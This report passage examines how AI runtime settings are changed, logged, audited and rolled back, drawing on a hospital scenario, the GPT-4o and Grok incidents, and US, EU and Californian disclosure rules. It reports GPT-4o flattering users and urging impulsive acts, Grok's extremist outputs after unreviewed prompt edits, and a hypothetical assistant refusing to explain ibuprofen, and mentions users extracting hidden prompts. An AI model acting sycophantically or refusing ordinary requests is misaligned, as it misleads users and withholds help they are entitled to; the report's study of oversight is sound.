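Ansari's ratings have been only partly checked. A second rater independently scored the readiness of seven of the 20, agreeing exactly on five and judging the other two, both methods of verification, one step less ready. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two raters scored 0.74 when large disagreements counted more than small ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. The second rater scored only readiness, so the finding about deployers rests on Ansari's judgement alone.

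## When a setting changes, who must be told and how completely can it be undone?

A hash or a proof can tie one answer to one setting, but the hospital will change its settings many times. It might strengthen its caution policy on a Friday and find on Monday that the assistant refuses to explain what ibuprofen does. One edit might reverse the change, but only for answers the model hasn't yet written.

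### Three kinds of undoing

At a minimum, the hospital can stop the adjustment so that it no longer affects new answers. Restoring the exact model and settings from before Friday is harder, because it requires someone to have saved them.

| Setting | How to stop it | What an exact restoration needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Delete or replace the text | The old text, including what every other company added at the time |
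| Conditioning token | Send the old marker | The old marker, plus the earlier weights if the model has had more training |
| Steering vector | Set the strength to zero | The old vector, layer and strength, if the new vector replaced one |
| Weight interpolation | Lower the adapter's strength or load another file | A saved copy of the earlier weights |
| Decoding-time guidance | Remove the code or set its strength to zero | The old code, its second model or scorer, and the sampling options |

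If someone has written a setting into the weights, for example by storing a vector as a bias, undoing the change also requires an earlier copy of the weights file.

The hospital might hope to calculate lost weights instead of storing them. If it still has the blend $\theta$ and the cautious version $\theta_1$, the ordinary weights are

$$\theta_0 = \frac{\theta - \lambda\theta_1}{1-\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.6, a blended weight of 2.2 and a cautious weight of 3, the calculation (2.2 − 1.8)/0.4 = 1 correctly recovers the ordinary weight. But computers round weights when they store them. If the file held 2.19 instead of 2.2, the result would be 0.975, an error two and a half times as large as the rounding. At λ = 1 the calculation is impossible, because the blend contains nothing of the ordinary version. It is safer to keep the original file and check its hash after loading it.

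The third kind of undoing is to remove what the adjustment left behind. This is much the same whichever mechanism made the adjustment, because the traces come from the model's answers. Those answers remain in open conversations, and the assistant may also have stored something in its memory of a patient, such as a note that a certain dose is fine. In July 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's daily memory summary with separate entries that the model reads and updates during conversations. Separate entries should be easier to delete selectively, if someone can tell which ones were written under the faulty setting. But a bad setting can now also alter the memory during a conversation.

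If the supplier trains its next model on patients' ratings, a week of bad answers could influence an assistant that the hospital installs months later. Restoring the old setting doesn't help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose, so the hospital also has to know whom to contact.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

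| Time | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version of the model |
| About 24 hours later | Finished restoring it |

The new prompt took effect while the faulty weights were still in use, so changing a prompt can temporarily reduce a problem even when the prompt didn't cause it. Restoring the old weights took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

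OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. But OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin had earlier written that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, could compare the system prompt from the sycophantic period with its replacement only because a user had extracted both. The earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Both explanations may be partly right, but OpenAI has not published a record that would let an outsider weigh them.

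Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI restored the earlier system exactly. The company said that users were back on the previous version of GPT-4o, but did not say which system prompt it was using. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also announced plans to refine its system prompts against sycophancy, so OpenAI may have restored the old weights with new instructions.

OpenAI said even less about the traces left in users' ratings and stored memories. It acknowledged that memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse and that ratings can favour agreeable answers. Ratings from that weekend could therefore have made a later model sycophantic too. OpenAI did not explain in either statement what it had done with the ratings or memories from those days.

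OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. The company promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

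### Grok's unapproved and unpublished instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that xAI (now SpaceXAI) runs to answer people on the social network X. The bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that Neowin reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that it had circumvented the company's code review. According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, the problem lasted a few hours, and xAI did not explain how someone could make such a change without anyone noticing at first.

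Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three controls that xAI promised. The company would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would also add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team watch around the clock for incidents that automated systems missed. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

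In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI was already publishing its prompts, so outsiders could look for the cause. Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, guessed that the cause was published lines telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Two days later, xAI blamed different instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this text was not in the published history. He had suspected the wrong lines because the public record was incomplete.

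Willison also pointed out that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and argued that it should publish each one automatically when it goes into use. Another programmer, Ian Bicking, doubted that the prompt fully explained the model's behaviour, because a small change of wording does not make other companies' models racist. If he is right, removing the instruction stopped the behaviour but did not fix the weakness that had allowed it.

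The incident also affected a newer model, Grok 4. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a meme about "MechaHitler" and used that name. xAI could delete its own instruction but not all that people had written about the result. It added a new instruction telling Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and this time it published the change.

SpaceXAI seems to have since stopped publishing its prompts. It last updated its collection of prompts on GitHub on 18 November 2025, although it was still updating other projects there in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company had released a new flagship model. It is unlikely to have used the same prompts for nine months across a change of flagship. Outsiders cannot check whether the extra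 reviews and the monitoring team still exist.

### What a useful change record holds

A good record would have shortened both investigations. For the hospital, one entry might look like this.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Caution policy 14, replacing 13 | Identifies what to restore |
| Hash | One code covering every part of the setting | Confirms that the restored setting is identical |
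| Author | The engineer who wrote the change | Gives investigators someone to ask |
| Approval | The chief pharmacist, before the change took effect | Separates a bad decision from an unauthorised one |
| Time | 02:10 on 3 March to 09:45 on 4 March | Limits the search to certain answers |
| Traffic affected | A tenth of conversations, with their reference numbers | Shows which patients to contact |

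The last two fields save the most work. If the assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, about 13,000 took place while policy 14 was active, but only about 1,300 used it. Without the reference numbers, staff would have to check all 13,000 or contact patients whose conversations never used the new policy.

Some systems need a log entry for each answer. Anthropic explains in its published instructions for Claude Opus 5 that its safeguards redirect some questions from the more capable Claude Fable to Opus 5, on average in less than 5% of sessions. Users can also switch models mid-conversation. A record of which model the hospital had selected that day would therefore be wrong for some answers.

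An administrator who can change a prompt can often edit the log as well. One defence is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

$$h_n = H(r_n,\ h_{n-1})$$

Here $r_n$ is the new entry and $H$ is the hash function. Altering entry 5 changes its hash and therefore every later hash. If the auditor already holds the hash of entry 9, the hospital cannot rewrite entry 5 without the auditor noticing.

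The auditor should receive each hash when the change happens, because dates in a log are easy to fake. Willison keeps a public history of Claude's prompts in Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, and openly dates each entry to when the original prompt was dated, not when the entry was made. This makes the history more useful to readers, but a company could use the same feature to make a late approval look early.

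A record also contains only the changes that someone enters in it. Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May had bypassed the review, and could presumably have bypassed a log too. To guard against this, the hospital's server could hash the setting it is about to use, start only if the hash matches an approved entry, and repeat the check while running.

### What US agencies can ask for

US federal rules cover some of these changes, but only for models that the government buys. They would apply to a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital but not to a private one. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director known as M-26-04, carries out President Trump's order that language models bought by the government be truthful and politically neutral. It sets two levels of disclosure.

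At the minimum level, an agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. A vendor could supply all four without disclosing any runtime settings.

At the optional second level, an agency that wants more assurance can ask for the system-level prompts and the types of output that filters block. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can also ask which controls the vendor has added, such as system prompts, fine-tuning, classifiers and filters. The hospital could ask the same of a software firm that supplied another developer's model.

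M-26-04 does not mention steering vectors or guidance during decoding. Its list of third-party controls only gives examples, so a broad reading would include both. It is less clear whether the memo covers a developer that steers its own model. The closest item covers actions that affect how factual the outputs are, but it is listed under training, and a developer could argue that steering at runtime isn't training. Vought also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose weights. An agency that follows this advice can't calculate λ for a blend.

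The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It addresses changes only in a footnote, which suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) makes that suggestion a requirement. Under its standard contract clause, a vendor must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content moderation if they are reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the outputs. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level, and the vendor must let the government log and audit its interactions with the model.

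The list of changes that require notice doesn't include system prompts. Some prompts would count as safety policies, though a line telling the assistant to favour one pharmacy probably wouldn't. The department can ask for prompts that materially affect behaviour, but a vendor might change one the day after supplying it.

The words "reasonably likely" also make the duty depend on the vendor's own forecast, which can be wrong. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle, and its tests had looked good. A vendor in the same position could honestly conclude that it had nothing to report. Requiring vendors to report the hash of every new setting would avoid this problem, but the department would receive many notices about trivial changes.

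Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises M-26-04 for other reasons. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the large developers already had contracts. xAI, for example, signed an 18-month contract in September 2025. Vendors also evaluate their own models and receive the complaints about them, and the public sees very little of what they disclose. Hickok's organisation had joined others in warning the government against using Grok, so this is an opponent's assessment. However, the memorandum's wording supports the point about existing contracts.

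### European and Californian rules

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report to the EU's AI Office on their most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) quotes Measure 7.1, which requires the report to include the system prompt and to state the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different instructions and which topics it should refuse.

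Measure 7.1 requires a company to describe how it intends the model to operate, which may differ from the settings actually in use. The measure does not name steering vectors, blends or decoding rules, though a company that used one to enforce its principles might have to mention it. The report goes to a regulator, so a company can comply without showing its prompt to the public or to a hospital that rents the model.

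California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly addresses catastrophic risks. A developer of a very large model must publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report's required contents include intended uses and supported languages, but not system prompts or other runtime settings. A new prompt would probably not count as a substantial modification.

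None of these rules would require the hospital to tell patients that it had changed how cautious the assistant is. A patient who got different answers in January and March would have to ask whether the setting had changed.

### Which companies publish their prompts

Voluntary publication goes further than these rules in that anyone can read the result, but few companies do it. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in November 2025.

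| Company | Published prompts in November 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for the Claude apps, with a history of changes | Still publishing in November 2026 |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Yes, for Grok on several services | No update after 18 November 2025, as of September 2026 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None for their leading models | No sign of a change by April 2026 among the major labs |

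The last entry is based on Willison (2026), *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, which described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. Some programming tools are more open. For example, Mistral released the source code of its Vibe programming agent with the main prompts in separate, readable files.

Anthropic has published dated versions of its system prompts since August 2024, so readers can find changes that nobody announced. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes versions from 30 October and 9 November. The October version lists extra safety measures on Claude Fable for biology, cybersecurity and research on language models. The November version, which describes a later release of Fable, lists them only for biology and cybersecurity. The page does not record who made the change, who approved it or why.

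The published text is only part of what the model receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. Claude's reply described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to a separate block of instructions. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but Anthropic's published text confirms other additions by naming six kinds of reminder that the company may insert during a chat, such as one for long conversations. It doesn't give their wording. Someone who read only the main prompt would miss these additions, as with the hidden notes in WhatsApp's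 help pages.

The prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agents for programming and office work, are not in the collection. More importantly for the hospital, updates to the published prompts don't apply to the API, the service through which other companies rent the model. For example, under the Opus 5 prompt, if a parent asks about a dose of a children's medicine, Claude should ask for the child's age and weight if it has neither, then look up the product's label. If the lookup fails, it should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. Parents using Anthropic's own app benefit from this rule, but parents using the hospital's assistant, which is built on the same model through the API, benefit only if the hospital writes a similar one.

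Renting a model through an API doesn't guarantee an empty prompt either. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the correct answer, which the model could only have taken from text that OpenAI had added. The added text remained when he supplied his own system prompt. Another user extracted what appeared to be the rest of it, including an instruction about how long answers should be, though Willison could not confirm the wording. The default length matters to a hospital because a shorter answer about ibuprofen may leave out a warning, and the hospital's own change record would not show that OpenAI had changed the default.
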